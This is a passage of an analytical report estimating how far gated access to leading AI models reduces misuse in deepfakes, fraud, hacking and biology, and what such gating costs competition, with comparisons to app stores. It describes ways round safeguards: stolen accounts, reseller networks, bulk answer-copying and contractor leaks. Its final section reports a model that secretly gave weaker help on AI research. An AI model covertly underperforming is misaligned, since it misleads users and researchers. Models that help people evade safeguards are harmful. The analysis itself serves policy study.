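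Download counts measure how easily people can get models made for forbidden topics, but they are very weak evidence of what people do with them. Downloading one of these models is not a crime or a sign of one. Many people want them for fiction about sex between adults, and a company's servers may download the same file many times. The counts can also understate harm, because one person can use a single copy for years or pass it on.

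The web services built on such models are somewhat better evidence. Lin and colleagues found 188 web applications that appeared to offer uncensored text. In their introduction, they report 543 models behind these applications, 173 of them without safeguards. In their detailed results, they instead report 636 models behind the 65 applications they could trace, and 98 distinct open models without safeguards, which powered 52 applications. The detailed figures seem safer to use because the researchers explain how they reached them.

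Of those 52 applications, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Most (71%) also gave customers a choice of closed models or models with safeguards. The researchers searched 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found only 32 that involved models without safeguards. Criminals who run such a model at home have no reason to advertise it, so there could be many more of them than the number of listings.

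A third of the 11,598 models (3,826) were also available on at least one of five other platforms, mainly OpenCSG and ModelScope. Smaller platforms copy popular models to attract users. These copies were not displacement, since nobody had forced the models off Hugging Face, but they would weaken any later attempt at removal. If Hugging Face deleted all the models, a third would still be available elsewhere.

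### Criminal services that ran on gated models

An earlier study with the same lead author found many criminals using gated models. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) examined 212 offerings from 2023 that promised help with malware, phishing emails or scam websites. Fourteen were services advertised on underground markets and forums, and 198 were projects on Poe and FlowGPT, websites where people can build chatbots on top of existing models.

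OpenAI or Anthropic models powered 196 of the 198 projects. This may not reflect a strong preference for gated models, because the people who made the projects could choose only from the models that the two websites offered. The underground services had a freer choice, and six of the seven whose models the researchers identified used OpenAI's.

These sellers probably chose OpenAI's models for their quality. In the researchers' tests, two older OpenAI models with few restrictions did better at writing malicious code and phishing material than the two open models that other offerings used. But this choice made the sellers dependent on OpenAI. When it retired those two models in January 2024, three of the services stopped working, and they were still unavailable in March.

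OpenAI retired the models because they were out of date, so this was a kind of accidental experiment. It suggests that withdrawing a hosted model can shut down criminal services built on it, at least for a few months. The evidence covers only three services, though, and their customers could have switched to competitors. New services were still appearing that June.

Reporting individual projects achieved less. The researchers told Poe and FlowGPT about their findings in autumn 2023, and three-quarters of the 198 projects were still available the following March. So *b* in the formula, the share of harmful use that a gate stops, was low on these two websites even after the researchers' report.

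The services probably did only modest harm at the time. The researchers asked nine of them for code to exploit two known flaws and got 50 attempts, none of which worked. In a test with 83 people, participants recognised 78% of the AI-written phishing emails, compared with 69% of ordinary ones. Some buyers complained that sellers took their money and sent nothing. Today's models are much more capable, so a similar service could be far more dangerous.

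The two studies can't show that criminals moved from gated models in 2023 to open ones in 2025. The first started from advertisements for criminal services and the second from models without safeguards, so each study's findings depend mostly on where it looked.

The hackers Anthropic caught in 2026 are better evidence of what skilled offenders prefer. Several of them could presumably have run an open-weight model without monitoring, but they used Claude, and some stole API keys to do it. They accepted the risk of monitoring and bans, so they must have expected Claude to be considerably more useful, which suggests that *q* was well below 1 for them.

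### Deepfake models after Civitai's ban

Image models offer a clearer case, because a popular channel closed on a known date. Civitai lets people share files that adapt a general image model to a particular style or subject, including a specific real person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on the site, with 14.9 million downloads by December 2024. Of the roughly 2,100 deepfake models they classified by hand, 96% depicted women.

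Not all of this use was sexual, though the models' tags may understate how much was. Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its own pages, so uploaders had a good reason to avoid sexual tags. Of the celebrity models, 14.5% were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% were tagged "nude".

In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited new laws and pressure from payment processors. 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper the creation of sexual deepfakes, "at least temporarily".

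Users had begun organising to save the models before Civitai announced the ban, and the company gave uploaders a short period before it removed them. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users uploaded over 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Hugging Face had previously hosted far fewer deepfake models than Civitai, with 197 compared to 1,884 in the sample that Hawkins and colleagues classified by hand.

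The 5,000 models are about 15% of the number on Civitai in December 2024. They are a smaller share of the number at the time of the ban, because users were adding almost 2,400 a month by the end of 2024. So most of the banned models did not reappear in that collection. But volunteers probably saved the popular ones first, which would mean that more than 15% of use survived.

Other users moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site. In July 2025, it also restricted sexual models and models of celebrities because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. This is a rare case in which users met similar restrictions on the site they moved to. A payment processor serves many sites, so its rules can reduce displacement in a way that one site's rules can't, at least among sites that need card payments.

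4chan, an anonymous message board, doesn't depend on its users' card payments in the same way. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports a brief rise in the sharing of deepfake tools there in July and August 2025 and treats it as possible displacement from Civitai. However, the rise came two months after Civitai's ban and fits the timing of Tensor.Art's restrictions much better. Some users may have tried Tensor.Art first because it was also convenient, and turned to 4chan only when Tensor.Art imposed restrictions too.

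By early 2026, 4chan users had a dependable supply of adapted image models for making deepfakes. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes in 41 days of posts from one of the site's boards. The board's users shared thousands of these models, most of them for depicting female celebrities, and the researchers found that the models were difficult to remove from the internet for good.

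This suggests that committed users can get around a deletion, but it doesn't show what fraction of deleted models survive. Models that nobody saved could not be shared, so they could not appear in the data.

Civitai's ban also seems to have targeted a part of the problem that was becoming less important. Private individuals made up 55.8% of the targets that Cui and colleagues found, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Much of that difference comes from the choice of website, because the best-known earlier site allowed only celebrities as targets. But many newer tools can work from an ordinary photo, without a special model of the person, so banning such models does little to protect someone whose classmate or colleague uses one of those tools.

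*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face by searching for words such as "undress", "realistic" and "girl". Most of these words are also common in descriptions of harmless image models, so the total doesn't show how many deepfake tools were left.

### When a deepfake site closed

A second test came the same spring, when the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025 and the large deepfake site MrDeepfakes shut down a week later after losing a critical service provider. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

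Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied whether activity fell on three other websites, including 4chan. They used posts in each site's other pornographic categories to predict how many deepfake posts there would have been without the law and the shutdown. Actual activity stayed at or above the prediction on all three sites. Requests for new deepfakes also rose.

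Their method accounts for anything that affects a whole website, such as a seasonal rise in visitors, but it handles changes specific to deepfakes less well. AI tools were improving quickly in 2025, which would have increased deepfake posts compared with other categories even if MrDeepfakes had stayed open. On one of the three sites, the increase began before either event. Civitai's ban came in the same month, so some of the new activity may have come from Civitai.

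A rise elsewhere also doesn't show whether the total went up or down. To find out, the researchers would have had to subtract the posts that no longer appeared on MrDeepfakes, and some of its users may have stopped. The study does make it unlikely that the law had a large general deterrent effect in its first few months. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that the three sites were taking deepfakes down, so users had little evidence that anyone would enforce the law.

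### How far open-weight models trail gated ones

In the deepfake cases, people who moved could keep using equally good tools, so *q* is close to 1 for anyone who looked for them. For someone denied access to a leading language model, *q* depends largely on how good the best open-weight model is at the task they want to do.

Ee and Kraprayoon give the most recent estimate of the overall lag, which is eight months. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated an average of around three months, using a combined score from many benchmarks. The two estimates use different methods, so they don't show that the lag has grown.

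The eight-month average lag comes from general tests, so it may also be wrong for hacking or biology. Kimi K2.7, whose maker usually publishes its models' weights, could write the same exploit demonstration as Fable, so there was no lag for that task. Finding and exploiting unknown flaws, as Mythos Preview can, is much harder. If the average held for this ability, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview in about December 2026.

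OpenAI made a more direct comparison in August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. Its researchers trained the model further, as a well-funded attacker might, to make it as capable as they could at biological and hacking tasks.

Even after this training, gpt-oss scored below o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had released in April 2025, so it was at least nearly four months behind OpenAI's hosted models in both fields. Its biological capability was at most slightly higher than that of other companies' open-weight models. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing it.

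That was a reasonable way to estimate marginal risk at the time, but the conclusion applies only to one model and the training methods its developer thought of, and attackers may find better methods later. The comparison with o3 also doesn't cover the open-weight models of late 2026, which are much stronger. Each new release would need its own test, and most countries don't require companies that publish weights to run one.

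### Access that leaks through the gate

People without approval can sometimes get access to a gated model instead of switching to a weaker one. Outsiders got into Claude Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's contractors and had access from the day it launched. They reportedly used it only for harmless tasks, so the leak may have caused no damage. But it shows that vetting the organisations in a programme is not enough, because access also depends on the security of every supplier that works with them.

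Stolen accounts are a much larger source of leakage for ordinary models. In the year to May 2023, the security company Group-IB found ChatGPT logins in data that malware had stolen from over 101,000 devices. That figure is old, and it includes logins that thieves may never have used. For example, a thief looking for bank details may not notice a ChatGPT password in the same data.

Resellers open large numbers of accounts, often under false details, and sell access to customers in countries or companies that the developer excludes. In February 2026, Anthropic described one such network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. The developer sees only the reseller's accounts, so an identity check gives it no information about the person who typed the request. Monitoring also works less well, because requests from many customers are mixed together and one customer's requests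 may be spread over many accounts.

Some of these accounts are instead used to collect a model's answers in bulk and train a rival model on them. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy customer.

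Anthropic competes with these companies and has argued for tighter controls on their access to advanced chips, so it has an interest in making the copying look important. It is unclear how much the copying improved their models, because the companies also had their own data and researchers. But all three publish open-weight models. If copying made those models even modestly better at harmful tasks, it raised *q* for everyone gated developers turn away, including people who never tried to get around a gate.

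## An estimate of how much gated model access reduces misuse

Gates on leading AI models probably prevent about 28% of the biological harm that novices would otherwise do with AI's help, 15% of the harm from casual sexual deepfakes, 10% of the harm from skilled hackers who use AI, and 3% of the harm from AI-assisted organised fraud. These central estimates are rough and depend mostly on judgement. The lowest plausible figure is 1% or less for every group, and for hackers it is negative, which would mean that gates increase the harm.

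In this estimate, the gates are all the checks that leading AI companies apply to models on their own servers, from refusals and bans to vetting for the strongest models. The baseline is a world where the same companies offer the same models without checks. The net reduction is *R* = *c* × *b* × (1 − *d* × *q*). Here *c* is the share of AI-assisted harm that would run through these companies' models, and *b* is the share of that harm the gates stop. *d* is the share of the people stopped who carry on with an open-weight model or without AI, and *q* is the share of their harm they still do.

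### Which app-store results carry over

After Google began blocking risky sideloaded apps in Singapore, malware scams in the first half of 2024 were 83% below their late 2023 level. That is a generous estimate of how much gating AI models would reduce misuse, because people who ask a model for a fake nude want the result, while the scam victims did not want the malware.

Experiments on warnings suggest how much to reduce Singapore's 83% when estimating the effect of gated model access. Browser warnings about malware and phishing, which protect the user, turned back 75–90% of people. Warnings that told would-be offenders they might be breaking the law cut attempts by 28–37%, so they were about 0.3 to 0.5 times as effective. Multiplying 83% by 0.4, the middle of that range, gives an estimate of 33%.

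Even 33% may be too high, since the banks' new defences probably caused part of the fall in Singapore. The figure also applies only to casual offenders, like most people in the warning experiments. The low value of *b* for casual deepfake makers is this figure rounded down to 0.3.

Tests of face-swap apps give a more direct central estimate. Of the 155 apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested, 46 had some safeguard, and 30 of those (65%) refused every attempt to make a nude image. The 65% doesn't need to be discounted for motive, because the testers were trying to make the same kind of image as an abuser would. But they didn't try to get around the filters, and the large AI companies' filters may work better or worse than these apps'.

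The gaps in malware rates between app distribution channels can't be used to estimate how much gated model access reduces misuse, because the channels have different users. The drop in audience when an app moves to a smaller store can't be used either, because a copied AI model works as well as the original.

### The values for each group

In the table, M marks a measured value, often for an older model or a slightly different group. J marks a judgement, and A marks a value from app stores. Of the 48 values, 39 are judgements.

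| Group | Quantity | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual deepfake makers | *c* | 0.2 J | 0.5 J | 0.8 J |
| | *b* | 0.3 A | 0.65 A | 0.9 J |
| | *d* | 0.3 J | 0.6 J | 0.9 J |
| | *q* | 0.7 J | 0.9 J | 1.0 J |
| Organised fraudsters | *c* | 0.4 J | 0.6 J | 0.85 M |
| | *b* | 0.1 J | 0.25 M | 0.5 J |
| | *d* | 0.7 J | 0.9 J | 1.0 J |
| | *q* | 0.6 J | 0.9 J | 1.0 J |
| Skilled hackers | *c* | 0.3 J | 0.6 J | 0.9 J |
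| | *b* | 0.2 J | 0.5 J | 0.9 J |
| | *d* | 0.8 J | 0.95 J | 1.0 J |
| | *q* | 0.4 M | 0.7 J | 1.1 J |
| Novices seeking biological help | *c* | 0.6 J | 0.8 J | 0.95 J |
| | *b* | 0.1 M | 0.6 J | 0.9 J |
| | *d* | 0.3 J | 0.6 J | 0.9 J |
| | *q* | 0.3 M | 0.7 M | 1.0 M |

**Casual deepfake makers.** Nobody seems to have measured how many of these people would use a mainstream chatbot if it let them. The best clue is from early 2026, when people used Grok's image generator to make sexualised images of real people. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, cite this as a case of a public model enabling harm "out of the box", without any skilled adaptation. This suggests *c* could be high, but dedicated nudify sites and apps already serve many of these users, so its central value is only 0.5. Anyone a chatbot refuses can find an equally good tool on those sites,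 so *q* is close to 1.

**Organised fraudsters.** Hughes, Collier and Thomas drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that criminals mostly used mainstream AI products, mainly for fraud, fake social media accounts and other schemes that were already highly automated. Since late 2024, ways round safeguards had become hard to find and usually worked for a week or less. Forum users turned to open models they could run offline, but these were slower and generally much worse. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards are a real obstacle for beginners.

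Gated access probably hinders professional fraudsters less. They can buy accounts from the many resellers on the forums, and a request for a friendly message to a stranger looks innocent. The high value of *c* comes from Lin and colleagues' finding that six of seven underground services ran on OpenAI's models. The central value of *b* comes from the same study, in which about a quarter of the criminal chatbot projects had disappeared some months after the researchers reported them.

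AI also seems to matter mainly in the early stages of fraud. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) examined discussions on Dread, a dark-web forum, and found that only 8 of more than 1,000 AI-related events concerned carrying out a fraud or extracting the money. The 3% estimate covers only AI-assisted fraud, so the reduction in all fraud would be smaller.

**Skilled hackers.** Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models whose developers can monitor and block them. That does not necessarily mean *c* is low, because hackers deterred by the monitoring belong in *b*, and Anthropic's records show that others used Claude despite it.

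The low value of *q* comes from the exploit-writing test ExploitBench. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, reports scores of 57.2 for Claude Mythos Preview and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model released in June. GLM-5.2's score is 37% of Mythos Preview's.

Harm may not fall in proportion to test scores, because experts can make up for a weaker model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a system that found all nine flaws with expert help but none on its own. That help drew on months of design work, so the result suggests a high *q* for skilled hackers and a low one for typical attackers. Saxe adds that attackers can remove an open-weight model's safety training and train it further for hacking, which could make it more useful to them than a closed model, so the high value for *q* is above 1.

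**Novices seeking biological help.** Most novices would probably start with a well-known chatbot, so *c* is high. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. This suggests that novices are less likely than hackers to continue after a refusal, although they can download a model that somebody else has already altered.

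The low value of *b* comes from the trial by Zhang and colleagues, in which about 90% of participants with AI reported no difficulty with safeguards. The values of *q* come from the uplift trials and are about 0.3 for biology problems on a computer, 0.7 for a typical laboratory task, and 1 for the core laboratory tasks, where AI gave no measurable benefit.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that, without any gates, novices would do 1,000 units of harm with AI's help, 800 of them with leading companies' models. Gates that stop 60% of those 800 units prevent 480 units at first. But suppose 60% of the people who are stopped carry on anyway, and do 70% as much harm as they would have done. They then cause 480 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 202 units of harm, so the net reduction is 480 − 202 = 278 units, or 28% of the original 1,000.

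For skilled hackers, 600 of 1,000 units would run through leading companies' models, and the gates stop half of those, or 300. Of the hackers who are stopped, 95% carry on, again doing 70% as much harm, so about 200 units return (300 × 0.95 × 0.7). The net reduction is 100 units, or 10%. Hackers are harder to stop than novices, but the larger difference is that they rarely give up.

The same calculation gives 0.5 × 0.65 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 15% for casual deepfakes and 0.6 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 3% for organised fraud.

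### Which quantities drive the answer

Moving one quantity between its low and high values, while the others stay at their central values, shows how much each one matters.

| What varies | Deepfakes | Fraud | Hackers | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (central estimate) | 15% | 3% | 10% | 28% |
| Only *c* | 6% to 24% | 2% to 4% | 5% to 15% | 21% to 33% |
| Only *b* | 7% to 21% | 1% to 6% | 4% to 18% | 5% to 42% |
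| Only *d* | 6% to 24% | 2% to 6% | 9% to 13% | 18% to 38% |
| Only *q* | 13% to 19% | 2% to 7% | −1% to 19% | 19% to 39% |
| All four | 1% to 57% | 0% to 25% | −8% to 55% | 1% to 78% |

The estimate for novices depends most on *b*, so better classifiers and fewer jailbreaks could make a large difference. The estimate for hackers depends most on *q*, which companies that gate their models hardly control. For deepfakes, the estimate depends most on how many people would use a mainstream model and how many would look for another tool after a refusal. No single change raises the estimate for fraud above 7%.

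The −8% for hackers combines strict gates with a very good alternative: 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 1.0 × 1.1). If everyone the gate stops moves to a model that serves them better, stopping more people does more harm.

The widest ranges require all four values to be wrong at once, which is more likely than it sounds because a better open-weight model would lower *c* and raise both *d* and *q*. The ranges are also judgements, and different ranges could change the conclusion. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compared four ways of releasing a model under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanently controlled access came out best in 18% of them, but that share fell to 8% with narrower ranges and rose to 32% with wider ones.

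### What happens as open-weight models catch up

The estimate for hackers is 19% when the alternative is 40% as useful as the gated model (*q* = 0.4). It falls to 10% when *q* is 0.7, 4% when *q* is 0.9 and 1.5% when the alternative is just as useful. Over the same range, the estimate for novices falls only from 36% to 19%, because 40% of the novices stopped are assumed to give up. If open-weight models also became so easy to use that only 10% gave up, the estimate for novices would fall to about 5%.

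Open-weight models may already have closed much of the gap in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that they lag by four to seven months, and Barry estimates six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. At that pace, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview by about November 2026. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. The central *q* of 0.7 for hackers is a compromise between GLM-5.2's score in June and full equality.

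If *q* were 0.4 for the seven months after Mythos Preview's launch and 1.0 from then on, the reduction would average 6–7% over the first two years, nearly all of it in the first seven months. A newer gated model can open another gap, but only in capabilities the old one lacked.

A percentage reduction also doesn't show whether total misuse is growing. If AI-assisted hacking would double without gates, it would still rise by 80% with gates that prevent 10% of it. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaw disclosures in October 2026, nicknamed "Black October", that people took as a sign that AI's cyber risks were becoming real.

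### Rare harms and the value of delay

The 28% for novices is a poor summary of the danger in biology, because almost all the expected harm comes from an event that is unlikely in any given year. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the chance that an individual or very small group causes an epidemic. In Righetti's scenario, AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning an attack. Without further precautions, the yearly chance of such an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%.

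Righetti equates this with about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. "Expected" means an average over possible outcomes. Most years would have no deaths, but a single epidemic might kill 2.5 million people. If a gate held back the whole increase for six months, it would prevent about 6,000 expected deaths. Holding back a quarter of it would prevent about 1,500.

Such a delay could be well worthwhile even though it would make no visible difference in more than 99 cases out of 100. Six months at the lower risk reduces the chance of an epidemic by only about 0.4 percentage points.

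These figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for yearly deaths in the AI scenario is 1,200 to 305,000. The experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave a median increase of 6,000 instead of 12,000. No published trial has shown AI helping novices as much as the scenario assumes.

Delay is worth more if defenders use it to remove the danger for good. Commey gives a formula for the chance that they finish in time:

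*P* = *μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Here *τ* is the length of the head start in years, *μ* is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, and *λ* is the rate at which attackers find a substitute. A rate of 2 a year means an average wait of six months. The formula assumes that each side's chance of succeeding at any moment doesn't depend on how long it has been trying.

If the head start lasts six months and attackers need six months on average to find a substitute, defenders who need three months on average have a 63% chance of finishing first, and those who need a year have a 26% chance. In Commey's more pessimistic example, attackers need three months on average and defenders need two years. A one-year head start then gives defenders only an 11% chance of finishing first, and an unlimited one would barely raise that chance, because attackers usually find a substitute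 long before defenders are ready.

### How this compares with published estimates

The closest published forecast covers biology. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about epidemics that people cause, deliberately or accidentally, and that kill more than 100,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if the law also required leading models to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

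That is a fall of 68%, far above the central estimate of 28% for novices. Much of the difference comes from the experts' assumption that no leading open-weight model would be available. The formula gives 70% when *c* and *b* are at their high values, *q* is at its low value and *d* is at its central value. This is close to the experts' 68% partly by luck, because some of their figure comes from DNA screening, which would also stop people who never used AI. The published summary doesn't separate the effect of restricting access from the effect of screening.

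Another reason for caution is that forecasters have erred in both directions. Most participants in that survey did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. In a separate survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the core laboratory tasks in the 2025 trial, but only 5.2% did.

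*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) offers a more detailed method for cybersecurity. It uses expert judgement to divide AI's help to attackers into a higher chance of success, more attacks, and the ability to reach more valuable or better-defended victims. *q* combines all three, although a criminal who moves to a weaker model might launch just as many attacks but succeed less often.

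Mosk's study of Project Glasswing comes closest to measuring the effect. Mosk compared the flaws disclosed by Glasswing companies with those disclosed by Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's rules exclude. The Glasswing companies more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese ones. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, but Mosk calls this result suggestive because only 13 companies had access.

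The number of exploited flaws did not clearly change. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing companies disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell because the companies disclosed many more flaws that attackers weren't using. Fixing those flaws may still prevent later attacks, but the study found no measurable fall in attacks so far.

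This does not contradict an estimate of 10% for hackers. Mosk's comparison shows what happened when some defenders had the model. Attackers lacked approved access throughout, so the comparison can't show how many attacks they would have carried out with such access. The counts are also too small to reveal a modest effect. At 6.5 exploited flaws a month, researchers would need about 19 years of data before a change and 19 years after to detect a 10% fall reliably.

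## What gating costs competition and open research

Gating mostly burdens people it was not meant to stop. App developers pay commissions because they have no other way to reach customers, security firms compete with rivals that got a stronger model first, and models refuse biologists' ordinary questions. Courts and regulators have examined app stores closely, and Europe has changed its rules, so some effects on fees and prices are measurable. The evidence on gated AI is newer and consists mostly of testimony, company figures and a few tests of how often models refuse legitimate work.

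### How control of a store becomes market power

For years, developers could sell iPhone apps only through Apple. This allowed Apple to charge large developers a standard commission of 30% on digital sales, and smaller ones 15%, without the risk of losing them to a cheaper store.

A store's owner may also compete with the developers it charges. Apple takes up to €3 when a rival music service sells a €10 subscription inside its iPhone app, but keeps the full €10 when it sells an Apple Music subscription at the same price. In March 2024, the European Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion for stopping music services from telling iPhone customers about cheaper subscriptions available outside the app.

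Review can also keep rivals out. Until 2024, Apple banned iPhone apps that streamed a whole catalogue of games, because it wanted to review each game separately. The ban protected customers from unreviewed games, but it also protected Apple from services that could have replaced much of what its store sells. Both purposes may be real, and outsiders often can't tell which matters more to the company.

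### How a US court weighed security against competition

*Epic v. Apple* is the fullest examination of this problem. In 2020, Epic Games added its own payment system to the iPhone version of Fortnite, which broke Apple's rules. Apple removed the game, and Epic sued.

In 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected nearly all of Epic's claims against Apple. She accepted that protecting users was a legitimate reason for Apple to control distribution, and that human reviewers can catch scams that automated scans miss. An Apple executive also testified that Macs, which let people install software from anywhere, had a serious malware problem. But the judge suspected him of exaggerating for the trial, because he seemed not to have held this view before. She also found that Apple's 30% commission was not based on its costs.

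Epic had proposed that Apple check apps for malware and let others sell them. In 2023 an appeals court agreed that Epic had not proved this would work as well, partly because Epic had not explained how Apple would be paid for its technology. Nobody had measured how much harm exclusive distribution prevented, and that uncertainty counted against Epic, which had the burden of proof under American competition law.

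Epic did win on one point, and the judge ordered Apple to let developers tell customers about other ways to pay. Apple then allowed links to other payment options, but it charged up to 27% on purchases made through them and showed customers a warning before they left the app. In April 2025, the judge found that Apple had deliberately violated her order, and she banned the fee. An appeals court upheld that finding in December 2025 but reopened the question of whether Apple could charge some fee. A store can use the same kind of warning to protect customers from fraud and to protect its own income.

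### Fees, prices and entry in Europe and Britain

In March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act put something close to Epic's proposal into practice. Apple still checks every iPhone app in the EU, but other stores can sell them.

Apple offered developers in the EU new terms that reduced its main commission from 30% to 17%, plus 3% for those who used its payment system. Developers who accepted also had to pay €0.50 for each customer's first installation of an app each year, after the first million, regardless of the app's revenue. A developer whose app had three million such installations and €1 million in sales would owe €1 million in installation fees, whereas the old commission would have been at most €300,000. The lower rate was therefore worth little to developers of popular apps with low revenue per user.

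The fee also made it harder to open a store. AltStore PAL, one of the first, initially charged its customers €1.50 a year to cover what it owed Apple. Setapp Mobile closed in 2026, and its owner blamed Apple's complicated and changing terms. In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million for still restricting what developers could tell customers about cheaper offers. Apple then announced it would replace the per-installation fee with a 5% commission.

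Apple paid the consultancy Analysis Group for the best-known study of prices, which compared them in the three months before and after developers adopted the new terms. Developers' commissions fell by about 10 percentage points, but developers kept prices the same or raised them for more than 90% of products.

That suggests most of the early savings went to developers instead of customers. But three months is a short time for prices to respond, and few developers risked being undercut by a rival in another store. Lower commissions could also help customers in ways other than lower prices, such as by making more apps worth developing, but there seems to be no good public measurement of whether more developers entered the market.

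In October 2025, a British tribunal ruled that Apple had abused its dominant position by charging unfair commissions, and it rejected the argument that security made exclusive distribution necessary. The tribunal estimated that a competitive commission for distributing apps would have been 17.5%, and that developers had passed half of the excess on to customers. On a £10 purchase with a 30% commission, the excess is £1.25, of which the customer paid about 63p. This differs from the consultancy's finding on who pays, but both figures could be roughly right because the tribunal was estimating prices over many years.

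In the same month, Britain's competition regulator gave Apple and Google a special legal status that lets the regulator set rules for their mobile platforms. In February 2026, both companies offered commitments to review and rank apps more fairly.

The main lesson for AI is that security checks can be separated from control over sales, because Apple kept scanning apps for malware in Europe while its commissions fell.

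### Objections to registering with Google

On Android, the dispute is about whether developers should have to identify themselves to Google even if they never use its store. F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, called Google's plan to require this an "existential" threat in September 2025. F-Droid cannot force the volunteers who write its apps to register, and it does not want to register the apps in its own name because that would give it exclusive control over other people's software.

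The campaign Keep Android Open objects to the terms as well as the identity check. Developers must pay Google a fee, accept its conditions, hand over official identification, prove they hold their private signing key, and list their apps' identifiers. The campaign also fears censorship, since Google has removed apps at the request of authoritarian governments. A volunteer writing a privacy tool under such a government might have good reason not to give any company a copy of their passport.

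Google replies that it checks only who developers are, not what their apps contain. Since announcing the rule in August 2025, it has also made concessions, including the exemption for students and hobbyists and the 24-hour procedure for installing unregistered apps.

The Keep Android Open campaign counts nine steps in that procedure and calls it a trapdoor. It mainly objects that the procedure runs through Google Play Services, which Google can change at any time without updating the operating system or asking the phone's owner. This objection is stronger than the campaign's headline warning that Google will block every unregistered app with no appeal, because the nine steps it lists contradict that warning.

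Registered apps account for over 99% of Android installs, so the rule will directly affect few people. But F-Droid's users are concentrated among those few, and the overall figure doesn't measure how much the rule will burden them. The fear that Google might abuse its position also has some basis, because an American jury found in 2023 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly over Android app distribution.

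### Stronger models for selected firms

AI companies that decide who gets the most capable security models are choosing among competing businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. By early June, Anthropic had given access to more than 200 companies and governments.

Gated access probably gives admitted companies an advantage. In Mosk's comparison, companies in Project Glasswing more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws, and a security firm that can find twice as many flaws has a strong selling point. But no study has yet shown that customers moved to the selected firms, and access has since widened considerably.

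OpenAI has tried to spread the benefits through suppliers. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a partner programme in which vetted security companies can build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into products they sell. A small business can get some protection without being vetted itself, but it has to buy from a firm that OpenAI approved. This eases the burden on customers but leaves unapproved suppliers at a disadvantage.

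Anthropic and OpenAI also sell security products. A security company applying for access to either one's gated models may have to reveal its work to a competitor, which can then reject the application. There is no public evidence that either has turned down an applicant for competitive reasons. App stores had the same conflict of interest, and the relevant documents came out only after years of litigation.

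A clearer conflict arose over AI research. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, its 319-page safety document disclosed that the model would secretly give weaker help with building advanced AI systems. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026), Goldman reports that Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own AI research while hindering others. Within a day, the company apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

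Anthropic estimated that the limits affected about 0.03% of use, but they could still have affected much of the work they targeted, because that work is rare. If one user in 2,000 was building advanced AI systems and everyone used the model equally, 0.03% of all use would equal 60% of those developers' use. Secrecy added to the harm because researchers who got a weak answer could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or the limits had weakened its answer. Any measurements they made in this area might therefore have been wrong.

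### An approval list without published criteria

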